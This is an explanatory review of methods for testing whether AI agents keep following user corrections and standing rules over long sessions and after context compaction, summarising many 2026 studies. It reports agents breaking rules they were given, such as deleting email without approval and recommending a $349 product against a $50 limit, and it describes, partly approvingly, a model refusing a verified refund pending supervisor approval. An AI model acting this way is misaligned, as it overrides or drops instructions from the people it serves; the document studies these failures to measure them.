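Higher compliance when an agent has a note doesn't prove that the note's content caused the improvement. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content matters for agents that store experience from earlier tasks. The agents stored some of this experience as complete logs of successful attempts and the rest as short lessons, such as advice to refine a search that keeps returning unrelated results. The researchers kept the heading above the lessons but deleted the lessons, corrupted them, or replaced them with strings of symbols or irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."

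Agents depended much more on logs than on condensed lessons. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a team of agents running on Qwen3-235B succeeded in 78.4% of tasks. Success fell to 47.8% when the researchers replaced the team's reference logs with logs from unrelated tasks, but only to 77.6% when they replaced its condensed lessons with symbols. Newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the same pattern.

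In a system that stores only condensed lessons, removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success in all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference. Comparing only runs with and without memory would have wrongly attributed the benefit to the lessons' meaning. A retention test should therefore include a control with a dummy note that has the same heading, format and length as the real one. For example, a note about the project's colour scheme could replace the note about pnpm.

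This doesn't show that agents disregard stored corrections, because the lessons were general advice that a capable model might follow anyway, whereas a correction such as "use pnpm" is specific and goes against a default. Zhao and colleagues also found that experience of either kind mattered little in question-answering tasks where the model already knew enough.

The measure used, overall task success, can also stay level while behaviour changes. In some cases, agents succeeded without the lessons and failed with them. One agent had to report a refund, and a lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was visible. The agent cited this advice, skipped the details and failed the task. It had remembered the lesson but applied it where it didn't fit. If lessons help in some runs and hurt in others, the average success rate may be almost the same without them. A retention test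 avoids this problem by scoring the specific action the correction concerns.

### Complying without remembering

An agent can also do what the user wanted for reasons unrelated to the correction. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured two such reasons in four coding agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol. The agents had to add a feature to a small web application, and each feature had two valid implementations, such as returning a task's identifier as a number or as text.

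With no similar code to copy, the agents chose the same default implementation in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing files used the opposite implementation and the task asked the agents to follow the project's conventions, they used that implementation instead in 359 of 360 runs. Agents also copied existing code when the researchers gave no guidance about the choice. In four open-source projects, they matched the error-handling style of the closest existing code in all 945 successful runs that the researchers could classify.

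Either influence can make an agent appear to remember a correction it has forgotten. If a user asks for numeric identifiers, an agent that has forgotten the request will still use them, because they are the default. If a user asks for text identifiers, the agent may use them because it is copying a file that it repaired after the correction. One repaired file may not be enough to cause this. Agents adopted the non-default style in 21% of runs when one of the three existing files most closely related to the new feature used it, 49% when two did and 96% when all three did. In a long project, each piece of compliant work could therefore make the next one more likely, even if the agent no longer has access to the correction.

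The no-correction control described in the previous section starts before the correction and shows the agent's default behavior. To find out what the repaired files contribute, a tester needs a second control that keeps them but removes the correction from the conversation and persistent memory. Compliance in this control comes from the project itself, so the agent would probably repeat the error in a project without those files.

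A stricter method is to make every file contradict the correction. Zhu, Xu and colleagues did this with two of their implementation choices and two agents. Without guidance, the agents never produced the requested implementation in 60 runs. With a written rule stating that it took precedence over the existing code, they produced working code that followed the rule in 59 of 60. With a code example but no rule, they succeeded in only 38. Since neither the agents' defaults nor the files favoured the requested implementation, the rule must have caused the compliance.

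That near-perfect result differs greatly from the 55.0% in Zhou and colleagues' diagnostic, but the tasks differed too. Zhu, Xu and colleagues gave the agent one rule about the code it was about to write and stated that rule's priority. The diagnostic included 29 rules, some of which applied only at the end of a task. Few users add "this takes precedence over the existing files" when they correct an agent, so 59 of 60 is closer to an upper limit for a fresh, carefully worded correction than to an estimate of ordinary retention.

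State left over from earlier work can also produce a false success. In early trials, Mishra and Mishra found that some agents issued refunds as soon as users mentioned them. The later probe was then scored as a success because the refund was already in place. They changed the scoring so that a run succeeds only if the required state comes about during the probe session. For pnpm, the equivalent is to look for the command in the probe's log, because an earlier installation may have left pnpm's files in the project.

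### Justified refusals, inability and scoring errors

Some agents remember a correction and have a good reason not to act on it. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 complete transcripts of the earlier customer-support sessions, it succeeded in only 75% of the tasks with revised facts, compared with 100% for the three models in their main comparison. Its own transcripts from the test showed that it quoted the right refund amount but declined to pay, objecting that the trail of changes "traces back only to my own confirmation messages" and asking for a supervisor's approval. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct, since someone trying to trick a company into a larger refund might behave just like the test's user. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all the tasks under the same condition, so not all recent Anthropic models were this cautious.

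A scorer who recorded these refusals as forgetting would have ranked the more cautious agent lower on memory. The complete-transcript condition prevents this mistake by ruling out missing information as the cause. The tester can then read the agent's reason for refusing, remove the obstacle (for example, by adding a supervisor's approval), and rerun the probe.

An agent may have other legitimate reasons to depart from a stored preference. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents give remembered preferences too much weight, includes decisions that affect a group, where the agent shouldn't assume that everyone shares the user's tolerance for uncertainty. In the coding example, if the developer later asks for npm because a deployment server doesn't support pnpm, running npm there is not a recurrence.

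Prompts can cause refusals too. Before settling on their final prompt, Poikarayil and colleagues tried one that encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. With the new statement and three unrelated ones in its context, Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer to 34 of the 74 questions. With the final prompt and the same kind of context, it answered all 74 correctly. An agent may therefore seem unable to use what it remembers because its instructions make it cautious.

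An agent that can't follow a correction leaves a different log. If pnpm isn't installed, for example, the agent may try it, get an error and fall back on npm. To test for inability, the tester can make the corrected action the whole task, such as "install this library with pnpm". An agent can pass this test and still fail at more complex tasks. With full transcripts in view, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in only 60% of the customer-support tasks that required it to combine several remembered facts. It did well on tasks that needed no memory, so basic tool use wasn't the problem.

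The scoring may also be wrong. Poikarayil and colleagues' text-matching program rejected "goalie" when the expected answer was "goaltender", and accepted the obsolete value "rugby union" when the expected answer was "rugby". Mishra and Mishra had a person label 100 runs without seeing their program's results. The person and the program agreed on 93. In the other seven, the program had missed a value that the agent did use, often because the agent had reformatted it. The true ignore rate may therefore be somewhat below 0.45. Language models used as judges also make mistakes. The one in Zhou and colleagues' system judged 45 of 48 test items correctly.

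How much these errors matter depends on whether they are equally common in every condition. Suppose a judge gives credit to a share *s* of compliant runs and wrongly gives credit to a share *f* of non-compliant ones. If the true compliance rate is *c*, the measured rate is

*f* + (*s* − *f*)*c*.

With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the invented rates from the previous section change from 20%, 60% and 90% to 22%, 56% and 81.5%, but the normalised retention score, (56 − 22) / (81.5 − 22), is still 0.57. The error cancels because it shifts and scales all three rates in the same way. It does not cancel if the judge is more lenient in one condition, for example because agents just reminded of the correction mention it in their replies. The tester should therefore have a person check a sample from every condition without knowing which condition each item came from.

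### Which condition tests which explanation

Few tests need every comparison. If compliance is low, the best place to start is the log, which shows whether the correction was in the agent's context. If compliance is high, the tester should first run the no-correction control.

| Possible explanation | Condition that tests it | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The correction never reached the context window | Put the stored note into the context by hand | Compliance rises |
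| The stored note lost something important | Replace the note with the user's original words | Compliance rises |
| The correction lost influence during the task | Repeat it just before the probe | Compliance rises |
| The record of the old behaviour competes with the correction | Replace that record with unrelated text of the same length | Compliance rises |
| The agent gives the correction low priority | Add a statement that it takes precedence over other considerations | Compliance rises |
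| The agent has a good reason to refuse | Supply the missing approval or remove the conflicting request | The agent complies, and its earlier reply gave that reason |
| The agent can't perform the corrected action | Make that action the whole task, with explicit instructions | The agent still fails |
| The agent's default was already right | Run the probe from a copy saved before the correction | Compliance is just as high |
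| Existing files show the corrected pattern | Keep the repaired files but remove the correction from the conversation and memory | Compliance stays high |
| Having a note helps, whatever its content | Replace the note with an irrelevant one of the same format and length | Compliance stays the same |
| A checker enforces the rule | Keep the rule but switch the checker off | Compliance falls |
| The judge or scoring program is wrong | Have a person score a sample from each condition without knowing the condition | The person's scores differ, especially in one condition |

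## Measuring how compliance falls with distance from the correction

A correction can lose influence as text and work accumulate after it, even while it is still in the context window. A decay curve shows how often agents comply at several distances from a correction. An occasional reminder may be enough if compliance falls slowly, but a reminder every hour would do little if compliance drops within a few turns and then levels off.

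### Estimating the curve

To estimate a decay curve, a tester chooses several distances, runs the same probe many times at each one and plots the share of runs that comply. The runs can be separate conversations or copies saved from longer sessions. With separate conversations, every point comes from different runs, so the curve can be smooth even if each agent switches abruptly from pnpm to npm, because the switches can happen at different times.

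A common way to fit a line through the points is logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bd*

Here *p* is the probability of compliance and *d* is the distance. Each extra unit of distance multiplies the odds of compliance, *p* / (1 − *p*), by e^*b*, so *b* is negative if compliance falls with distance.

The tester also needs to run the no-correction control and the restated-correction condition at every distance, because compliance in either can change as the project and the history grow. Plotting the normalised retention score instead of raw compliance accounts for both changes.

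In *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, a model first writes a shopping-cart module. The user then tells it to store all money as whole numbers of the smallest currency unit, makes an unrelated request, and finally asks for the complete module. The study counts a run only if the code followed the rule straight after the instruction, because runs in which the agent never took up the correction would lower measured compliance at every distance. The test resembles a real correction because the rule arrives after a first draft, but with only one unrelated request, it measures compliance at only one distance.

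### What counts as distance

Testers can measure distance from the correction in turns, tokens or intervening tasks. Twenty short remarks from the user add twenty turns but few tokens, and they may all belong to one task.

How a developer should respond to the decline depends on its cause. Trimming command output should help if the cause is the amount of text. If the cause is a change of task, trimming won't help much, and the developer should repeat the rule when the new task starts. All three measures grow together in ordinary sessions, so a tester has to vary one while holding the others steady to find the cause.

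### Eight rules at six depths

Gamage produced the most detailed decay curves, from 4,416 trials with 12 models from eight providers. The agents read eight formatting rules at turn 2, and at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 the user asked for a report on a server fault. Three rules required every response to start with "STATUS:", include an incident number and end with a fixed tag. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

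The trials had three arms. In the plain arm, the agents had only three basic tools. In the cloud-tools arm, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, for the last part of the conversation. In the padding arm, the added descriptions had a similar length and structure but covered only monitoring data.

With Mistral Large 3 in the plain arm, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Every report at every depth still contained the incident number and began with "STATUS:". The closing tag was slightly less reliable, at 93–100%. Gamage recorded results for individual rules with four models. The share of their plain-arm reports without bullet points was:

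| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma 4 31B broke the rule only twice in 363 trials, both times in the cloud-tools arm. Gamage couldn't establish why, but the result shows that a rule need not weaken over 23 turns.

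The results for individual rules support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but its compliance with the other three prohibitions never dropped below 87%. Qwen followed each prohibition except the one on bullet points in at least 90% of reports, yet it left out the required closing tag more than half the time at every depth. The pattern may therefore depend less on whether a rule is a prohibition than on how strongly a model tends to use bullet points in a long report. Every arm included the policy file, so there is no baseline for measuring that tendency.

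For Mistral, Gamage reports that prohibitions failed more often than requirements overall (*p* < 10⁻³³). The evidence that their failures also increased faster with depth is weaker, with a separate test giving *p* = 0.04.

As Gamage notes, part of the decline may come from agents copying their own earlier bullet points, to which nobody in the test objected.

For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke any rule. In the plain arm, the share of reports that broke a rule rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B and showed no clear trend for GPT-4.1. It was 100% at every depth for GPT-4o-mini, so compliance could not fall any further. All 12 models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

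### Safe Turn Depth

Gamage condenses a decay curve into one number, Safe Turn Depth (STD), the turn at which compliance crosses 50%. Let *t*ₖ be the last tested depth with compliance above 50%, *t*ₖ₊₁ the next depth, where compliance is below 50%, and CR the compliance rate. Drawing a straight line between the two points gives

STD = *t*ₖ + [(CR(*t*ₖ) − 0.5) / (CR(*t*ₖ) − CR(*t*ₖ₊₁))] × (*t*ₖ₊₁ − *t*ₖ)

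Mistral left out bullet points in 16 of 30 reports at turn 10 (53.3%) and 11 of 30 at turn 13 (36.7%), so

STD = 10 + [(0.533 − 0.5) / (0.533 − 0.367)] × 3 = 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 10.6

The agents read the rules at turn 2, so the crossing comes 8.6 turns after the rule. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from turn 5.0 to turn 16.7. Gamage gives 7.1 turns for Qwen. That figure follows from the plain-arm compliance rates of 60% at turn 5 and 37% at turn 10, but Gamage defines the measure for the cloud-tools arm, where Qwen's compliance had already fallen to 10% at turn 5.

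A crossing point makes sense only if compliance starts above the threshold and then falls below it. In the cloud-tools arm, Nemotron followed the bullet-point rule in fewer than half of its reports at all six depths, so its compliance never crossed the threshold. Gamage lists its Safe Turn Depth as more than 25, which misleadingly suggests excellent retention.

The 50% threshold is also arbitrary. Few developers would consider an agent safe if it used npm every other time, and for some errors an agent would comply half the time even without a correction. A more useful summary would be the distance at which the normalised retention score falls below a level chosen in advance, such as 0.8.

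### Separating turns from tokens

The cloud-tools arm adds text without adding turns, so Gamage could compare contexts of different lengths at the same turn. At turn 5, the average context held 12,623 tokens with the extra descriptions and 2,639 without them. In a regression on both measures, more tokens were associated with more failures (*p* = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸), while the number of turns had no detectable effect (*p* = 0.78).

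Yet the amount of text alone doesn't explain the results. The padding accounted for only 38% of the effect of the cloud-tool descriptions in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the text mattered too. Gamage ran the padding arm with only these two models, and there are no curves for individual rules for either. Token count alone doesn't explain Mistral's curves either. The extra 10,000 tokens lowered its compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but compliance was the same in both arms at turns 10, 13 and 25.

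Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, separated the number of steps from the length of the context more directly. Nine models carried out sequences of up to 32 operations, such as changes to account balances, and a program checked the final answer. Mittal gave them the same operations in three ways:

| Version | How the model received the operations | Change in the odds of success when the number of operations doubled |
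|---|---|---|
| Natural | One per turn, with the full history | × 0.64 |
| Compressed | One per turn, with a shortened history and the current state carried forward | × 0.50 |
| Padded | All in a single turn | × 0.67 |

Success fell faster with the shortened history, whereas it should have fallen more slowly if a long context caused the decline. Putting all the operations in one turn produced a rate of decline statistically indistinguishable from that of the natural version, though success started lower. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps drives the decline. The evidence against turn-taking as the cause is fairly good, but the evidence against context length is weaker because shortening the history also removed the model's earlier work, and that loss may have caused the faster decline.

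Mittal's results don't contradict Gamage's, because the two studies measured different outcomes. A sequence of operations succeeds only if every step is right. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, it completes *H* steps with probability *r*^*H*, which falls as *H* grows even if the agent is as reliable at step 30 as at step 1. A delayed probe gives the agent only one chance to apply the correction, so compliance falls with distance only if the agent becomes less reliable at each opportunity. The closest evidence of this in Mittal's data is a drop in average accuracy per step in long sequences, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, but early errors carried forward in these tasks. The models were also old, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

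The user's requests during a delay can affect compliance more than the length of the delay. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models draft research proposals under hard constraints. In one condition, the user only said "Continue" between the first draft and the final version. In another, the user kept asking for improvements, such as more novelty or an additional component. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence to the constraints averaged 3.77 for proposals written in one turn, 3.66 after six neutral turns and 3.45 after six turns with pressure. A stricter judge scored some of the neutral runs, so the drop from 3.77 to 3.66 may be an overestimate. Under pressure, adherence levelled off after the second turn instead of declining steadily. A test in which the user only asks the agent to continue may therefore underestimate how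 often a correction fails when the user keeps asking for more features.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured distance by the number of functions the agent had written. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent had a rule in its CLAUDE.md file to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". In runs without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so compliance could only come from the rule. In the main set of sessions, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts at 70% compliance would be at about 57% ten functions later.

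Results varied widely between tasks around that average. The odds of compliance showed no overall downward trend when the agent added a login system, but fell by 17% per function when it built an analytics dashboard. Within the dashboard task, compliance in files for interface components fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% for the sixteenth onwards, while it stayed high in page and layout files. Agents tend to write different kinds of code early and late in a task, so comparing early functions with late ones mixes the effect of distance with the effect of the type of work. Using the same probe at every distance avoids this problem. McMillan noticed the trend only while analysing the data, and recommends a separate replication.

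### Results on newer models

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, on safety rules such as asking for approval before deleting any email. An agent first receives a task and a rule, then has a short or long conversation about other things, and finally resumes the task. In half the runs, the user restates the rule at that point. The researchers used 103 scenarios and ran each one five times per condition. GPT-5.5's results were:

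| History | Rule restated? | Task completed safely | Task completed, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| Short | No | 90.3% | 1.0% |
| Long | Yes | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| Long | No | 76.3% | 12.4% |

A long history did almost no harm when the user restated the rule, and relying on the original statement did none when the history was short. Only the combination caused trouble. Shen and colleagues measure this by subtracting the effect of not restating the rule in a short history from its effect in a long one:

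(76.3 − 88.7) − (90.3 − 89.3) = −13.4 percentage points

The other four large models also broke the rule more often when the history was long and the rule was not restated, doing so in 8.9–9.7% of runs. This is the best evidence that models from 2026 can stop following a rule that is still in their context. However, the study tested standing instructions rather than user corrections, and it used only two history lengths, which is too few to show the shape of the decline.

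The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 very short turns. Recent models accept far more text than that, so a rule can lose its influence long before the context window is full. But the short and long histories differed in the number of turns, the number of tokens and the intervening topics, so it is impossible to tell which of these mattered.

Some recent models still comply well over shorter distances. In Kruthof's test, six turns of pressure changed GPT-5.4's average adherence by only 0.01 points on the four-point scale when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge. Individual failures still occur. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product costing more than $50, and the model recommended $349 headphones at turn 17.

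### How many runs a curve needs

Most points on Gamage's curves rest on 30 trials. If a model complies in 15 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for its true compliance rate is about 33% to 67%. With 30 trials per point, two compliance rates near 50% would have to differ by roughly 35 percentage points for a test to have a good chance of detecting it. Mistral's drop from 73% to 33% is large enough to detect, but the 95% confidence interval for its size is wide, at about 17 to 63 points.

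Smaller declines require far more runs. For a comparison between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of runs needed at each distance is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 80% to 70%, it is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Reaching that precision at six distances, with both controls at each, would take about 5,200 runs. Fitting one curve to all the distances takes fewer runs than comparing them in pairs, provided the curve has roughly the right shape. A straight line on the log-odds scale would fit Mistral's results but not Nemotron's.

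Repeating a scenario adds less information than running a new one. Shen and colleagues compared 515 matched pairs of long-history GPT-5.5 runs, restating the rule in only one run of each pair. In 11.5% of pairs, GPT-5.5 completed the task safely with the restatement but broke the rule without it. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 8.7% to 14.3%. But they came from only 103 scenarios, so the researchers allowed for the similarity between repetitions and got 6.4% to 17.1%, nearly twice as wide.

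It also makes sense to measure compliance at more points close to the correction. Kruthof's models changed little after the second turn, and in McMillan's sessions the first omission typically came at the fourth function. Gamage's earliest probe came three turns after the agents read the rules, so it could not have distinguished a sudden early drop in compliance from a failure to adopt the rules at all.

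*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) offers a possible reason to measure compliance soon after a correction. It compares the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B with and without an earlier exchange about a plan in its context. The difference shrank by a factor of 4.1 between the first action after the plan and the second. But in Qwen3 the difference grew over time, and a change in internal activity doesn't show whether an agent still follows the plan.

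### Time to the first violation

A developer may care less about compliance at turn 50 than about how long the agent goes before it first runs npm again. Averaging the time to the first violation doesn't work, because some runs end without one. If an agent installs four libraries correctly and then finishes the task, the tester knows only that the first violation would have come after the fourth opportunity. Statisticians call such a run right-censored. Leaving such runs out would make retention look worse than it is, and treating them as permanent successes would make it look better.

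Survival analysis uses these runs for as long as they last. The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies to the safety of multi-turn dialogues:

*Ŝ*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ), over all opportunities up to *t*

Here *Ŝ*(*t*) is the estimated share of runs without a violation through opportunity *t*, *n*ᵢ is the number of runs still under observation and without a violation just before opportunity *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the number of those runs that have their first violation at opportunity *i*.

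Suppose 20 agents reach a first opportunity to use npm, and four use it. The estimated share still complying is 1 − 4/20 = 80%. Four of the remaining 16 agents then finish without needing another library. Of the 12 that need one, three use npm, so the estimate falls to 0.80 × (1 − 3/12) = 60%. Counting the four finished runs as successes would give 65%, and discarding them would give 56%.

The method assumes that runs that ended early would have gone on to behave like the others, which may not hold in a retention test. An agent that avoids new libraries because it remembers the complaint will have few opportunities to break the rule, so its runs will drop out of the calculation. Giving every run the same planned opportunities reduces this problem.

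Compliance decays when the hazard rises. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) defines the hazard as the risk of failure in a given round among conversations that haven't failed yet. A survival curve falls even if the hazard is constant, so a falling curve isn't evidence of forgetting. For example, if an agent always has a 5% chance of using npm at each opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in 20 opportunities is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, although its retention never changes. Shen and colleagues derive a similar formula and point out that it depends on the number of opportunities to break the rule rather than the number of turns.

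*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested whether six models kept to the commitments of a film's story. After 20 turns, 42% of runs with GPT-5.2, the model that lasted longest, had avoided a conflict, and 3.5% of all 600 runs reached turn 100 without an explicit one. A story contains many commitments that a model can break, so even a low, steady risk of breaking each one could cause a steep decline in the share of runs without a conflict.

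Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, report 84,540 runs in which agents chose at each of 20 steps between taking a small reward, which ended the run, and waiting for a larger one. About 82% of the agents never took the small reward, so their runs were right-censored. Another 6% took it at the first step, after which the average risk was low. The pattern varied by model. Some had a nearly constant hazard, some failed mostly at the start, and others had a second peak late in the run. The task involved temptation rather than a correction, and the models were mostly small or old. But if these patterns appeared after a correction, early failures would suggest that the agent never took it up, and late failures that the correction had lost influence.

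An agent can follow a rule again after breaking it. In McMillan's main set of sessions, the agent left out the required comment at least once in 756 of 1,150 runs. After the first omission, it still included the comment in 55% of functions, without anyone pointing out the mistake.

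## Testing whether a correction survives context compaction

In the distance tests, the correction stayed in the context window, but compaction can remove it. A tester therefore needs to measure separately whether the summary still contains the correction and whether the agent follows it after compaction.

### When compaction happens and what it keeps

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that agents often compact before reaching the context limit because a model's performance worsens as its context window fills. Anthropic's *Compaction* lists a default compaction threshold of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000 for developers who build on the company's models. OpenAI also lets developers set a threshold. In Claude Code, the threshold depends on the model and the user's settings.

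The model then receives the history, followed by a request to summarise it. Anthropic's default request is for a summary that lets the model continue the task without the original text. The summary should contain anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but the request doesn't mention the user's rules.

A summary written to this standard while the agent is debugging the date picker can therefore leave out the complaint about npm, which the agent dealt with hours ago. The omission has no effect until the agent next needs a library.

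Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, add that some kinds of text tolerate compression much better than others. One sentence can replace a long debugging log without harm. But if "never modify the production database without a migration file" becomes "be careful with the production database", the agent loses the requirement to use a migration file. They tested Claude Code's compaction prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20 real agent configurations. Only 53% of the safety rules survived one compaction, although the prompt included an instruction to keep them. More rules survive in real coding sessions, which the next section covers. In those sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

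Whether a rule survives compaction also depends on where the user wrote it. Afterwards, Claude Code re-reads the project's main CLAUDE.md file and up to five files that the agent has read or edited, so much of the code comes back word for word. But a rule in a subfolder's CLAUDE.md enters the conversation only when the agent opens a file there, and Anthropic warns that compaction summarises it away along with the rest.

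### ConPact: 15 rules in long histories

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPact to measure this loss. They wrote 15 standing instructions, three for each of five types:

| Type | What the rule governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but never send them |
| Information | What it may read or reveal | Don't open files in the confidential folder |
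| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several equally valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | What its replies look like | Use only bullet points |

Each rule has four framings, with or without the opening "For the rest of this session" and with or without a label marking it as important. The researchers insert the rule into the first user message, the middle one, the last one before compaction, or several chosen at random.

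The histories come from three scenarios and are each about 100,000 tokens long. Each chat history joins an average of 128 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each tool-use history joins about seven recorded runs of the Hermes agent. Each research history is a single run in which the user writes once and the agent searches the web on its own. Pairing 50 histories with 15 rules gives 750 instances per scenario for each compactor. Unless stated otherwise, the rule is in the first user message and begins with "For the rest of this session", but has no label.

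Two of the compactors only remove text. Recent-5 keeps the last five turns, and LLMLingua-2 deletes words that a small model classifies as dispensable. The others are language models that write summaries, using either Anthropic's default prompt or Pi, a prompt from the agent framework OpenClaw. Pi gives the summary fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences the user mentioned. GPT-5.4-mini has a larger context window than the other models, so it received histories of 220,000 tokens, with 300 instances per scenario.

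GPT-5.4 then judged whether a reader could recover the rule from the compacted text. A paraphrase counted, but a vague resemblance didn't. The share of rules that survived was:

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent-5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
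| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The mean of these 24 figures is 17%, as Wang and colleagues report, but that average describes none of the compactors well. Without GPT-5.4-mini the mean is about 6%, and GPT-5.4-mini ranges from 6.7% to 98.0% with a single prompt. A heading for constraints helped both models a great deal in two scenarios, but both kept fewer rules with it in the chat scenario.

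The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, which are bug reports or requests for changes to a software project. In one issue, for example, the author told readers to ignore certain errors about tracing information. Coding agents had worked on these issues in runs of about 104,000 tokens, so nobody had to insert a rule. None of the first six compactors in the table kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. GPT-5.4-mini was not included in this test.

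### From the summary to the agent's behaviour

To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible answers, only one of which followed the rule. They asked it under four conditions. For tool-use histories that gpt-oss-120b had summarised with the Pi prompt, the results were:

| What the model had in its context | Compliance |
|---|---|
| The full history, without the rule | 46.1% |
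| The full history, with the rule in the first user message | 65.1% |
| A summary of the history that included the rule | 60.7% |
| A summary of the history without the rule, followed by the rule itself | 98.4% |

The first row serves as the no-correction control and the last as the restated-correction condition, so the normalised retention score is

*R* = (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 14.6 / 52.3 ≈ 0.28.

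Most of the 72% loss in the rule's effect arose because gpt-oss-120b made little use of a rule 100,000 tokens back, not because of compaction. In the second row, where the full history still contains the rule, the score is already only (65.1 − 46.1) / 52.3, or 0.36. Compaction lowered compliance by a further 4.4 points. To isolate its effect, a tester can divide the improvement that remains after compaction by the improvement that the rule produced in the full history. This gives 14.6 / 19.0, or 0.77, for tool use. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the research scenario, where compliance fell from 70.7% to 56.2%, so compaction did much more damage there.

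Compaction can even improve compliance. When Qwen3-30B answered the questions for tool-use histories, it complied in 45.7% of cases with the full history and 59.8% with a summary by gpt-oss-120b. A summary that keeps the rule moves it much closer to the question. But part of the rise may be unrelated to the rule, because the control used full histories and a model may choose differently after a short text. For example, LLMLingua-2 kept none of the rules in the tool-use scenario, yet compliance was 50.1%, four points above the control, which gives a score of 0.075 even though the rule is gone. A better control would be the summary of the rule-free history with nothing added, which the researchers had already produced for the restated condition.

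Agents also don't always follow a rule that survives in the summary. In the research scenario, 98.0% of GPT-5.4-mini's summaries with the Pi prompt contained the rule, but gpt-oss-120b complied in only 85.7% of cases after reading them. When the rule came after the summary, gpt-oss-120b complied in 99.0% of cases.

LLMLingua-2 kept only one of the 126 GitHub constraints, but gpt-oss-120b still chose the compliant answer in 80.2% of cases. With the best compactor, which kept 28.6% of the constraints, the model did so in 83.3%. The compliant answer was probably the more sensible choice in most cases, even without the constraint. A tester would need both measurements to see that compaction lost most of the constraints but did little harm to compliance. Corrections go against what the agent does by default, so whether it follows them should depend more on the summary than it did with these constraints.

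### What makes a rule more likely to survive

Rules survived compaction about 90% of the time when tool-use histories were 10,000 tokens long, and survival fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries hardly grew, so the compactor had to condense far more text into about the same space, which left less room for each rule. For the 100,000-token histories, summaries averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens, depending on the compactor and scenario. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) varied the length of the summary instead. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept a company policy dropped from 88% to 23%, and the agents' violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

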